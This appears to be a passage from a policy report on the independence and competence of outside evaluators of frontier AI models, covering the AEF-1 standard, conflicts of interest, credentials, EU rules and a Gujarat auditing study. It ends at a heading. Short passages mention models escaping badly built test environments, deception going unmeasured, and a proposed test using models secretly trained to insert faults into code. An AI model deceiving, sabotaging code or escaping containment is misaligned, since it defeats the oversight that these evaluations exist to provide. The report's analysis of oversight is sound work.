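Rotating evaluators wastes expertise when few people have it and it applies mainly to one developer. An evaluator who needs three months to learn a developer's systems spends a quarter of her time learning if she leaves after a year, but only a twelfth if she stays for three. A newcomer would probably miss the kind of fault that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues also expect a faster response after an incident from evaluators who already know the systems and have the permissions they need.

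Rotating evaluators between AI companies eases the worry about capture but makes the worry about secrets worse. A bank examiner can move from one bank to another because her employer supervises many. An AI evaluator could move from OpenAI to Anthropic, but she would take what she knew about one company into the offices of its rival, which is the leak that developers most fear. If she had to wait a year in between, a field with few evaluators would lose a skilled one for that year.

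AI systems also change much faster than nuclear plants. An evaluator who has been away for a year may find that little of her knowledge still applies. But a new evaluator is at less of a disadvantage, because much of what a long-serving one knows about a company's systems will be out of date.

Staggered terms would be a reasonable compromise. Two evaluators could each serve for two years, with one leaving every year, so that a newcomer always worked beside someone who knew the systems. The newcomer could write down whatever seemed strange in her first month, before her colleague explained it. These notes would preserve some of Scriven's distance with very little extra work, and a reviewer could later check which of the oddities the team had stopped reporting.

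Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, which makes such precautions more pressing than in a six-week pilot. They recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, a narrow right to redact them, and a published response from the developer with a plan for acting on the recommendations. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if other safeguards failed. Two of the researchers, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the idea.

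Their paper is less demanding about publication. Among the ways to ease developers' fears of embarrassment, it mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. METR accepted something similar in its pilot with four companies, perhaps as a concession it needed to make to get started. In a continuous arrangement, a developer could use such a clause to end the evaluation just as it became uncomfortable. If developers insist on a right to leave, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that they have used it.

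## The testers' own independence standard, AEF-1, and its critics

The open letter on embedded evaluators cites AEF-1, a standard that testers wrote for themselves, as an example of terms the field should codify and enforce. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026) that an evaluator could meet the standard while holding a job offer from the company under evaluation. The checklist that testers fill in does allow this, but other professions closed the same gap long ago, and testers could close it by adding a few questions.

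### Who wrote AEF-1 and who uses it

The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, publishes AEF-1. In the invitation to its launch event, the Forum promised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and RAND, among others. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and the standard deals with testers' independence, their access to the model or company, and what they tell readers. The three parts belong together because an independent tester may find nothing if its access is poor, and its findings are little use to the public if it cannot publish them.

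Some of the people who wrote AEF-1 do work that it covers. This is normal for a profession, and program evaluators also wrote their own principles. But testers who move between developers and nonprofits, and who share donors, had little reason to write strict rules about past jobs or donors' investments.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites Transluce's evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio's published principles as examples of early adoption. All three organisations had speakers at the launch. Adoption by a tester that had no part in writing AEF-1, or by a developer that made it a condition of its contracts, would be better evidence of the standard's authority outside the Forum.

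AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist, which METR has filled in and published in its reports. A checklist lets readers compare testers question by question, and a false "no" is easier to catch than a vague paragraph. But testers may address only the listed questions.

### Control, equity and employment under AEF-1

Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer's subsidiary would plainly fail this requirement. The clause is harder to apply to a firm that has nobody from the developer on its board but earns 60% of its income from that developer and could not survive losing the contract. A reader might well call that dependence financial control.

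Clause 2.4 requires the tester to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Under 2.4(3), for example, the tester must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the tester. The checklist question for 2.4(5) is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors.

The Forum's letter is stricter than these clauses. Besides its conditions on payment and other significant business, it rules out embedded evaluators owned or governed by any frontier developer, not just the one being evaluated. The Forum also writes that "far more work will be necessary" beyond terms such as AEF-1's.

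### METR's test of what an outsider would think

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's central test. In that test, METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. It then considers whether a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading these details.

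This test can cover ties that no checklist anticipates, such as a shared flat or a large debt. It is close to the American Evaluation Association's idea of a perceived conflict. Its weakness is that METR staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. Because friendships with developers' employees are common in their field, they may sincerely think a tie looks harmless when a stranger would find it worrying. METR could easily reduce this risk by showing the list to someone unaffiliated, such as a retired auditor, before each report.

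### What US law requires of financial auditors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has a similar general test for the auditors of listed companies. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she could not be objective. The SEC also imposes specific bans and can punish firms that break them.

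The SEC's ban on equity is the simplest of these rules. Members of the audit team and their spouses and dependants may not own any shares in the client, and the client, with few exceptions, may not invest in the audit firm. In January 2026, researchers proposed a system of audits for frontier AI in which lead auditors would hold no equity in the company they audit. This is weaker than the SEC's rule because a junior team member who runs the tests could still own shares.

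In October 2026, Anthropic published a broader criterion for its own evaluators, under which they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses free tokens from Anthropic in its research, so whether it fully meets the criterion is debatable.

Auditors also face limits on moving between audit firms and their clients. Someone who leaves a client to join its audit firm must stay out of any audit that covers a period when she worked for the client. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client, the firm generally cannot audit that company until a year has passed. Under the accounting profession's own rules, an auditor who talks with a client about working there must tell her firm and stay off the audit while the possibility remains open.

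The rule on former employees is harder to apply to AI models than to financial accounts. Accounts cover a fixed year, but a new model may reuse data, code and training methods from several earlier ones. An engineer who left a developer before it began training its latest model might still be judging her own work. A fixed look-back period, like those scientific journals use, would be easier to apply.

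After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the advisory work audit firms may do for the companies they audit. A firm may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems or run its internal audit, because it would later have to audit its own work. SEC rules also forbid fees that depend on the audit's outcome.

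### Past jobs and pending offers

Bak-Coleman's clearest objection to AEF-1 concerns the word "simultaneously". Someone who left OpenAI on a Friday could start testing its models for a nonprofit on Monday and truthfully answer no, as could a consultant whose contract ended last month. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

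Bak-Coleman gives three examples from published evaluations.

The evaluator who discussed a job at Anthropic while assessing it for METR did not work there, so the correct answer to the checklist question was no. METR disclosed the talks separately. An audit firm would have removed the evaluator from the engagement. The evaluator's financial interest may also have been larger than usual, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares.

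Tom Cunningham, an economist who joined METR from OpenAI in 2025, is credited for "Evaluations and infrastructure" in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. METR had disclosed it in a separate progress report, written largely for potential donors, which said he had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. Someone reading the risk report would have had to look there to find the connection.

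Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. This tie seems weaker because the two projects covered different subjects, and a sentence disclosing it would probably have been enough.

None of this shows that a former job changed a finding. Former employees may be unusually good at spotting a developer's mistakes, and some leave because they disapprove of the company. Readers can weigh these possibilities only if they know about the job.

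The general duty in clause 2.4 can fairly be read to cover all three cases, since each tie is a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. The objection therefore applies more to the checklist than to the standard as a whole, and Bak-Coleman himself claims only that no specific prompt would catch such ties. But under a general duty, the tester decides what is relevant, so an omission is easy to excuse as a difference of judgement. It would be harder to excuse if the checklist included a direct question about the past four years, which would have one correct answer.

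### Relatives and friends

Bak-Coleman illustrates several gaps with one hypothetical family. A brother and sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up a testing organisation, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to match those he gave up. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

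The example is deliberately absurd, but an auditor in the brother's position would have to withdraw. The SEC's rules disqualify a member of the audit team whose parent, sibling or adult child holds a role overseeing the client's financial reports, such as chief executive. The general duty in AEF-1 would presumably require the brother to disclose his sister's role, but disclosure alone would not stop him from writing the evaluation's conclusions.

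Friendship is harder to regulate. Gyges criticises METR's social ties to AI companies, pointing out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if he had lived with or dated the people he was auditing. A ban on friendships would be impractical in a field this small, but a tester could still disclose the closest ties without naming anyone, for example by saying that one member of the team shares a home with an employee of the developer.

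### Donors with stakes in AI companies

In his November post, Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before he co-founded Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build his map of these ties, and asked readers to report errors.

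Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that funded the industry's inspectors. The question is reasonable as one about appearances, but the comparison does not show whether donors would favor reassuring or harsh findings. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want reassuring reports about it, or harsh reports about OpenAI. Many donors in this field also give because they fear advanced AI, and might be disappointed by a finding that a model is safe. Bak-Coleman also did not identify any case in which a donor had changed a finding.

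After the post, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. This did not satisfy him, and in his December post he argued that the standard lets evaluators' donors leave their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

METR's funding rules illustrate the gap. On its face, the ban on gifts from employees of frontier developers covers a junior engineer at Anthropic who wants to give $100, but not an outside investor with $100 million in Anthropic shares. METR publishes a list of donors, but the list does not show what they own, so a reader would have to investigate each donor to find out.

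Testers may not know their donors' investments, and some donors would refuse to reveal them. AEF-1 could still require a tester to ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its budget whether they hold a significant stake in a frontier developer, and to publish the answer or the refusal. Under such a rule, readers of METR's assessments of Anthropic would not have needed Gyges to trace METR's funding to Anthropic's investors.

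### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access affects current evaluations. He is largely right, because AEF-1 covers only testers' conduct, and only the developer can promise to invite a critical tester back.

AEF-1 could at least make the problem visible by having testers report whether their contract guarantees them access to the developer's next model, regardless of what they conclude about the current one. Nearly all would currently have to report that they have no such guarantee, which would give developers some reason to offer better terms.

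### Goodfire and its investor

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025, about a year and a half before OpenAI admitted Goodfire as an embedded assessor. The public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over the company.

Clause 2.2 does not bar this arrangement, because it mentions only control by the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, and Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI, without breaking the clause. This looks like an oversight, since the standard's question on employment includes direct competitors. Clause 2.4(3) would still require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic has kept it.

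The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their panels. A member with a tie to a drug company has a relevant conflict even if the panel is assessing a competitor's drug, and may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Under this rule, Goodfire's staff could examine OpenAI's training runs and report their findings, but someone else would judge whether OpenAI was managing the risks adequately. Goodfire's actual role is close to this, since it is mostly formative.

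OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire raised a different conflict of interest. Takeover talks can influence a company's owners much as a job offer influences an employee, because a critical report might lower the price or end the talks. The checklist question about simultaneous employment would not reveal such talks. A question about any financial transaction under discussion would cover both a takeover and a job offer.

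### A tester that sells products to developers

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year, including $2 million from selling software that monitors AI agents to the developer of those agents. The developer then hires the same company to assess whether its monitoring works. A bad report could cost the company a fifth of its income. The company would also be admitting that its own product had failed, which is the self-review threat in the Yellow Book.

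Under AEF-1, the company would have to disclose the sales. It would fail clause 2.2 only if the sales gave the developer financial control, and a fifth of revenue might not be enough for that. The Forum's letter would probably exclude the company from embedded work, because $2 million is significant business for a firm its size. A financial auditor could not accept the equivalent job.

Apollo Research could be close to this position, because it is building a monitor for AI agents while also assessing OpenAI's safeguards. A conflict of this kind depends partly on whether OpenAI uses the monitor, which Apollo should state in its reports. Even without a sale, a tester with a monitoring product could be biased towards overstating risks, because finding a developer's monitoring weak helps make the case for its own product. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consultancy that sells technology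 services to large companies, and readers would need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic.

The table compares what the codes would require in both cases.

| Code | Goodfire, if Anthropic still owns shares in it, assesses OpenAI | A company assesses monitoring software that it sold to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclosure | Disclosure, and exclusion only if the sales amount to financial control |
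| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Disclosure and mitigation, or exclusion if the stake amounts to ownership | Exclusion if the business is significant |
| METR's policy | Mitigation if possible, otherwise disclosure | Mitigation if possible, otherwise disclosure |
| January 2026 proposal on equity | Nothing, because the rule covers lead auditors' own shares | Nothing, because the rule does not cover sales |
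| American Evaluation Association | Disclosure before accepting, then management of the conflict | Disclosure before accepting, then management of the conflict |
| US rules for financial auditors | No specific ban, because Anthropic is not the client, but the general test could require recusal | Recusal |

### How strict a tester's code can be

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 is far longer than the roughly one-page conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. This objection is weak, because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. His objection to its sources is stronger. By his count, nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, about a third are self-citations, and none engages with the large literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 could have taken a look-back period from almost any journal's policy.

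Testers have a good reason not to copy the auditors' rules in full. The people who know how to examine a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one, so a four-year ban on former employees would remove some of the most capable evaluators from the field. If evaluators instead had to disclose any such employment from the past four years, all of them could keep working, and each would only need to add a few lines to a report.

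The cardiologists' rule, which falls between disclosure and a ban, is probably the best model for the more serious ties. A tester who recently left OpenAI could build the software for an assessment of OpenAI and explain how the company works, while colleagues without such ties decided what the results meant. A tester negotiating a job with the developer should leave the team until the talks end, as an auditor would, because even her choice of what to investigate could affect her prospects.

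## Who is competent to evaluate: credentials in program evaluation and in AI

A tester with ties to a developer can leave the final judgement to colleagues without such ties only if those colleagues understand the evidence. Program evaluators have spent more than two decades defining competence in their field, and Canada's evaluators created a credential for it. EU regulators now face the same question about model testers, because developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to using "adequately qualified" outside evaluators.

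### How program evaluators defined competence

People come to evaluation from economics, psychology, education and other fields. A statistician may know how to compare trainees with applicants who lost the lottery for places, but not know what to do when the labour ministry asks her to drop a question. Around 2000, Jean King, Laurie Stevahn and colleagues in Minnesota tried to list everything an evaluator should be able to do. They asked 31 local evaluators about 69 competencies, and the evaluators agreed on the importance of 54.

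*Establishing Essential Competencies for Program Evaluators* (Stevahn, King, Ghere and Minnema, 2005) presents a revised list of competencies in six groups. Only one group, systematic inquiry, is mainly about research methods. The others are professional practice, which includes ethics; situational analysis, which covers the politics and interests around a program; project management, including contracts and budgets; reflective practice, or knowing one's own limits; and interpersonal competence, such as negotiating and handling conflict.

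The American Evaluation Association adopted its own list of 49 competencies in five domains in 2018. Evaluators rate themselves from 0 to 6 on each competency using the form in the Minnesota Evaluation Studies Institute's *2018 AEA Evaluator Competencies*, and nobody checks the answers. The list was still in use in 2026, when *Building Evaluator Competencies Through Graduate Education* applied it to an introductory university course and a practicum for novice evaluators.

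Evaluation associations in several countries list much the same domains of evaluator competence. But *Moving from guideline to measure to findings* (Gullickson et al., 2024) points out that these lists often omit valuing, the skill of deciding what counts as good and reasoning from evidence to a verdict. The omission is strange, since the profession exists to judge merit. An evaluator could do well in every listed domain and still not know how to argue that a four-point rise in employment made a training scheme worth its cost.

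### How a Canadian evaluator earns the credential

The Canadian Evaluation Society launched its Credentialed Evaluator designation in 2010. *Professional Standards for Evaluators* recounts that a group of experienced members had recommended three increasingly demanding levels, but that the society adopted only one. Volunteers built the system within a year, according to *Launching the Credentialed Evaluator (CE) Designation*. Canadians can work as evaluators without the credential.

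Applicants must belong to the society and have a graduate degree, or a graduate certificate or diploma in program evaluation, according to Three Hive Consulting's *So You Want To Be A CE* (2023). They also need experience as evaluators, and the rules for that experience changed in September 2024. They then describe how they have met the society's competencies, which fall into five domains: reflective, technical, situational, management and interpersonal practice. When the society launched the credential, applicants had to show education or experience in at least 70% of the competencies in each domain, so strength in one domain could not make up for a shortfall in another. Members of the society's Credentialing Board review the application, and there is no exam.

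*Technical practice* (Beaudin and Lifshitz, 2025) shows applicants what to write. For the competency on clarifying an evaluation's purpose and scope, its sample applicant explains that she first reads the program's documents and then meets its staff and other interested people. *Situational practice*, also by Beaudin and Lifshitz, describes another competency that includes recognising and monitoring political influences on the evaluation. The academics in the LSE study whom British officials pressed for changes needed this skill.

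About seven years after the launch, more than 300 of the society's 1,750 members, or roughly one in six, held the credential, according to the magazine Canadian Government Executive.

### Whether the credential improves evaluations

An outside review, *From the Outside, Looking In with a Smile*, concluded that the Canadian program had provided "proof of concept" for a credential run by a voluntary association. This is evidence that such a scheme can work as an institution, but not that credentialed evaluators do better work. To test that, researchers could collect reports by people with and without the credential, remove the names, and have experts score them. Even then, a higher score for credential holders might only mean that good evaluators are more likely to apply. Most published accounts of the Canadian program describe how the society designed and ran it, so its effect on evaluations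 is largely unknown.

Critics can fairly object to the time and effort the credential takes. Three Hive Consulting, whose leaders hold it and think it has value, still calls obtaining it "a daunting task". The society has offered applicants a group mentoring programme with monthly sessions (Beaudin and Lifshitz, *Program overview*). A large consultancy can give its staff time for this work, but a freelancer has to do it unpaid.

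The credential also excludes evaluators who learned the work in a community organisation and lack a graduate qualification, although they may understand the people a program affects better than anyone else on the team. And it is weak proof of quality, because an applicant who describes good practice convincingly may not have followed it when a client objected.

The American Evaluation Association has been more hesitant. In 1995 its board received a proposal for voluntary certification, and a task force reviewed the literature and surveyed evaluators, according to *Elizabeth Yuanjing Wilcox on Certification of Evaluators*. The association considered the idea again after Canada launched its program, but American evaluators still have only the self-assessment.

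The Canadian credential is probably a better sign of breadth than of skill. It is still useful to a client choosing between unfamiliar evaluators, and applicants have to think about politics and ethics as well as methods. But a regulator would learn little from a similar written application about whether a tester could find a hidden flaw in a model.

### Whom the EU counts as qualified

The Code of Practice covers what the EU calls systemic risks, which include help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Its Safety and Security chapter, available in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*, requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they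 have to see.

The Code lists three signs of expertise for all evaluation teams, including a developer's own. The first is a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience. The second is having designed a published test that has passed peer review or is widely used. The third is three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new. These are indications rather than strict requirements, so a self-taught engineer could qualify.

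The Code's criteria are narrower than those of the Canadian credential. They cover technical skill and knowledge of the risk, but not ethics, negotiation or communication. The conditions on security and secrecy mainly protect the developer, although a stolen model could also endanger the public.

The Code does bar developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A tester with private questions therefore has less reason to fear that the developer will use them to prepare its next model, which was the worry about FrontierMath.

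Under the Code, an independent evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The EU presumably means "operational" dependence in a narrow sense, such as relying on the developer's staff or systems for the tester's ordinary business. If the term also covered needing a developer's permission to study its models, hardly any tester would be independent.

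The European Commission's AI Office has to settle such questions. It gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI on August 2, 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July it had presented draft requirements for evaluators at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations, and it published a report on the workshop in October. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system the office is developing to score evaluators on both qualifications and independence. Participants proposed clarifications, as well as criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The feedback was positive overall but included concerns, and the office says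 its views may change.

Unlike a pass or fail, scores can show that a tester is highly skilled but only moderately independent. Adding the scores together, however, can let high skill make up for a lack of independence. If the AI Office gave up to ten points for each quality and required 12 in total, a tester with ten for skill and two for independence would pass, although readers would have little reason to trust its favourable findings. The Canadian society avoided this problem by setting a minimum for each domain, and the office could do the same.

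The office chose the workshop's participants for their experience in testing models or their published work on AI governance (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). This is reasonable, but it means some of those advising on the requirements probably expect to be scored under them, much as testers wrote AEF-1 for themselves.

The EU is stricter about its own advisers. Employees and contractors of AI developers cannot join the scientific panel that supports the AI Office, and panel members publish declarations of interest, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The panel's independence matters because it can warn the office about a dangerous model, but the panel does not have to staff every evaluation that the Code requires.

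### When a developer may go without outside evaluators

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, subject to three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

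This exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of last year's model. But the developer makes the comparison, and the reference model may have reached the market before the Code existed, possibly without any outside test. A change that quick benchmarks do not measure, such as a greater tendency to deceive, could also go unnoticed.

The other exemption applies if a developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it fails to appoint one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. While the Code was a draft, the think tank interface proposed a similar four-week search in its *Position Statement*, together with an accreditation scheme for evaluators. It argued that the exemption would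 allow for the shortage of evaluators, while a general requirement for outside assessment would encourage new ones to enter the market.

Stricter qualifications make the exemption easier to claim, because a developer can more easily report that nobody met them. Stricter independence requirements have the same effect, since an evaluator has to satisfy both conditions. Developers could also drive good candidates away with poor terms. A tester's refusal to sign a broad publication veto is not evidence of a shortage, so the AI Office should ask to see what the developer offered and why candidates declined.

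### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The UK has approached the problem through the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, the work of checking and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market and faced numerous barriers.

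The department planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification. This is roughly the order that program evaluators followed, and it starts with ethics, which the EU's criteria leave out. But the roadmap is partly a plan for economic growth, and dates from the previous government. Most of the 524 companies probably have little to do with frontier models, so the total is almost no guide to how many people could test one.

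### Evaluators' competencies applied to model testing

The American association's five domains can serve as a checklist for what the EU asks of model testers. Only the last row of the table has no close counterpart in program evaluation.

| Domain | What it involves in model testing | Coverage in the EU Code's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Designing tasks, bringing out a model's full abilities, spotting cheating, judging uncertainty | Good |
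| Professional practice | Managing conflicts of interest, refusing misleading work, reaching a defensible verdict | Thin: conflict-of-interest policies, but no ethical training |
| Context | Understanding the risk, the developer's incentives and the people a model affects | Partial: knowledge of the risk only |
| Planning and management | Negotiating access, time, budget and the right to publish | Thin: developers must supply resources, but testers need not show they can negotiate |
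| Interpersonal | Handling disputes over drafts, explaining findings to people outside the field | Absent |
| Secure handling of models | Protecting a model from theft and keeping it contained during tests | Good on protecting secrets, less specific on containment by outside testers |

Weak negotiation has already done damage, as in Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath. Checking for the Code's signs of expertise would not have revealed this weakness. Program evaluators treat negotiation as part of the job, and a testing organisation could easily hire someone who has negotiated publication rights with governments.

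Another gap is that most testers write for developers, regulators and other specialists rather than for the people a model's faults might harm. Those people also rarely help decide what to test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points to a framework for testing accessibility that calls for teams that include people with disabilities, and for trials in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where people use the technology. These methods would add little to a test of bioweapons knowledge, but they could reveal faults in a consumer chatbot that a team of engineers would not think to look for.

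Valuing, or turning evidence into verdicts, is weak in both program evaluation and AI model testing. Program evaluators have thought about it longer, but their competency lists would not guarantee that someone recruited from the profession could do it.

Of the skills needed to test AI models, security is the one program evaluators are least likely to have. A leaked list of trainees could cause real harm, but a leak from an AI test could also help someone break into a bank. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outsiders need to examine models' internal workings, and describes the threats and safeguards involved when they do so remotely. Deeper access therefore requires more security work from both the tester and the developer.

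Containment matters as much as secrecy, as the break-in from Irregular's misconfigured test environment showed. Testers have to assume that a capable model may escape a badly built test, a risk that evaluators of job-training programs don't face.

### A small pool with a shared outlook

Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They cite Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share professional networks, friends and "similar schools of thought" about AI's dangers. The researchers warn that this could produce a "monoculture".

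A second evaluation is less useful when both testers share the same outlook. Suppose each of two testers has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they learned the same methods from the same people and miss the same things, it stays at 30%. A developer that hires four such testers can truthfully advertise four outside evaluations, but the four may catch few more flaws than one would.

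The outlook also affects which dangers get attention. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen and her colleagues warn that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Frontier testers might make a similar mistake if they all concentrated on catastrophes and nobody examined, say, the advice models give to people in mental distress. Transluce has worked on that subject, so the field is not completely uniform.

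Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR.

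METR told Axios that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing eases the concern about independence, but an outsider would also want to know when he and OpenAI first discussed the appointment. There is no evidence that the appointment affected the investigation.

The political criticism is that friends at OpenAI might make a tester too lenient, while a commitment to effective altruism might make her too alarmed. These biases would not reliably cancel out, because she could exaggerate the danger from AI in general and still go easy on the company whose staff she knows. The critics also have interests. The White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself, and an executive facing an unwelcome report has an obvious reason to question its author.

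Developers and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to testing models. They are right about the skills, and the suggested alternatives have problems too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI for clients, has different professional connections but needs to keep its customers. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would be competent and would not be lenient out of friendship, but they would gain from a damaging report and from seeing a competitor's secrets.

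Mixed teams are a more practical answer. People from cybersecurity, public health or program evaluation could challenge the questions and conclusions of former developers. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to be neutral, meaning that they may have strong views on AI but must not let those views settle the finding in advance. Good intentions are not enough, because an expert's expectations can influence which evidence she notices, as forensic scientists have learned. A second reader who had not heard the developer's explanation would help, as with embedded evaluators.

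### Proficiency tests for testers

Credentials based on education and past jobs tend to keep the field closed to outsiders, because the most impressive experience is often at a frontier developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators instead prove their skill in independent proficiency tests, like those for forensic laboratories. Accredited bodies would run the tests and, where possible, hide some of them in ordinary work so that evaluators did not know they were being tested. Specialists could earn separate certificates and renew them periodically. None of this exists yet for AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues also belong to organisations that could benefit from a larger market for evaluation.

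One possible test would use ten small models, some of which the organisers had secretly trained to insert faults into a user's code. Each testing team would have a week to decide which models were safe. The organisers would need to include clean models, or a team that condemned everything would get full marks. With five of each, that team would score only five out of ten. A team that tossed a coin for each model would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right:

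(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

Such a test would let a newcomer with no connections at OpenAI or Anthropic show that she was as competent as their former employees. It would penalise false alarms as well as misses, which should interest both groups of METR's critics.

A proficiency test could also help with confidential work. In November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop, planned for January 2027, on evaluators inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks, among other things, how to credit work that evaluators cannot publish, whether to place evaluators in public tiers, and who should grade them. If the office relied on references from developers, a tester who had annoyed one might lose her grade as well as her access. The office would avoid that by using a proficiency test or by reading her past reports in confidence.

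The test has limits. A flaw that organisers plant in a small model may be much easier to find than one that arises by accident in a large one, and the test would need constant updating as models improved. A team may also apply an evaluation method perfectly when the method cannot support the conclusion, so Kalkar and colleagues want separate studies of whether methods are valid. A high score would also not show whether the team would publish an unwelcome result. A regulator would have to judge that from the tester's contracts and record, and score it separately.

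## Who chooses and pays the evaluator: an Indian experiment, public testers and new laws

A skilled evaluator may still write a false report if the company under evaluation chooses and pays her. Economists found certified pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat writing false reports on a large scale. When the economists changed how some factories got their auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Governments can also change the arrangement for AI testers, by doing the testing themselves or by regulating who hires private testers. Several American states passed laws on outside evaluators in 2026, but most of these laws deal with evaluators' qualifications rather than who hires them.

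### How Gujarat audited its factories

Under a 1996 court order, Gujarat's more polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate over an inaccurate report. A plant that submitted no audit could be closed and have its water and electricity cut off.

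Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

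### Four changes at once

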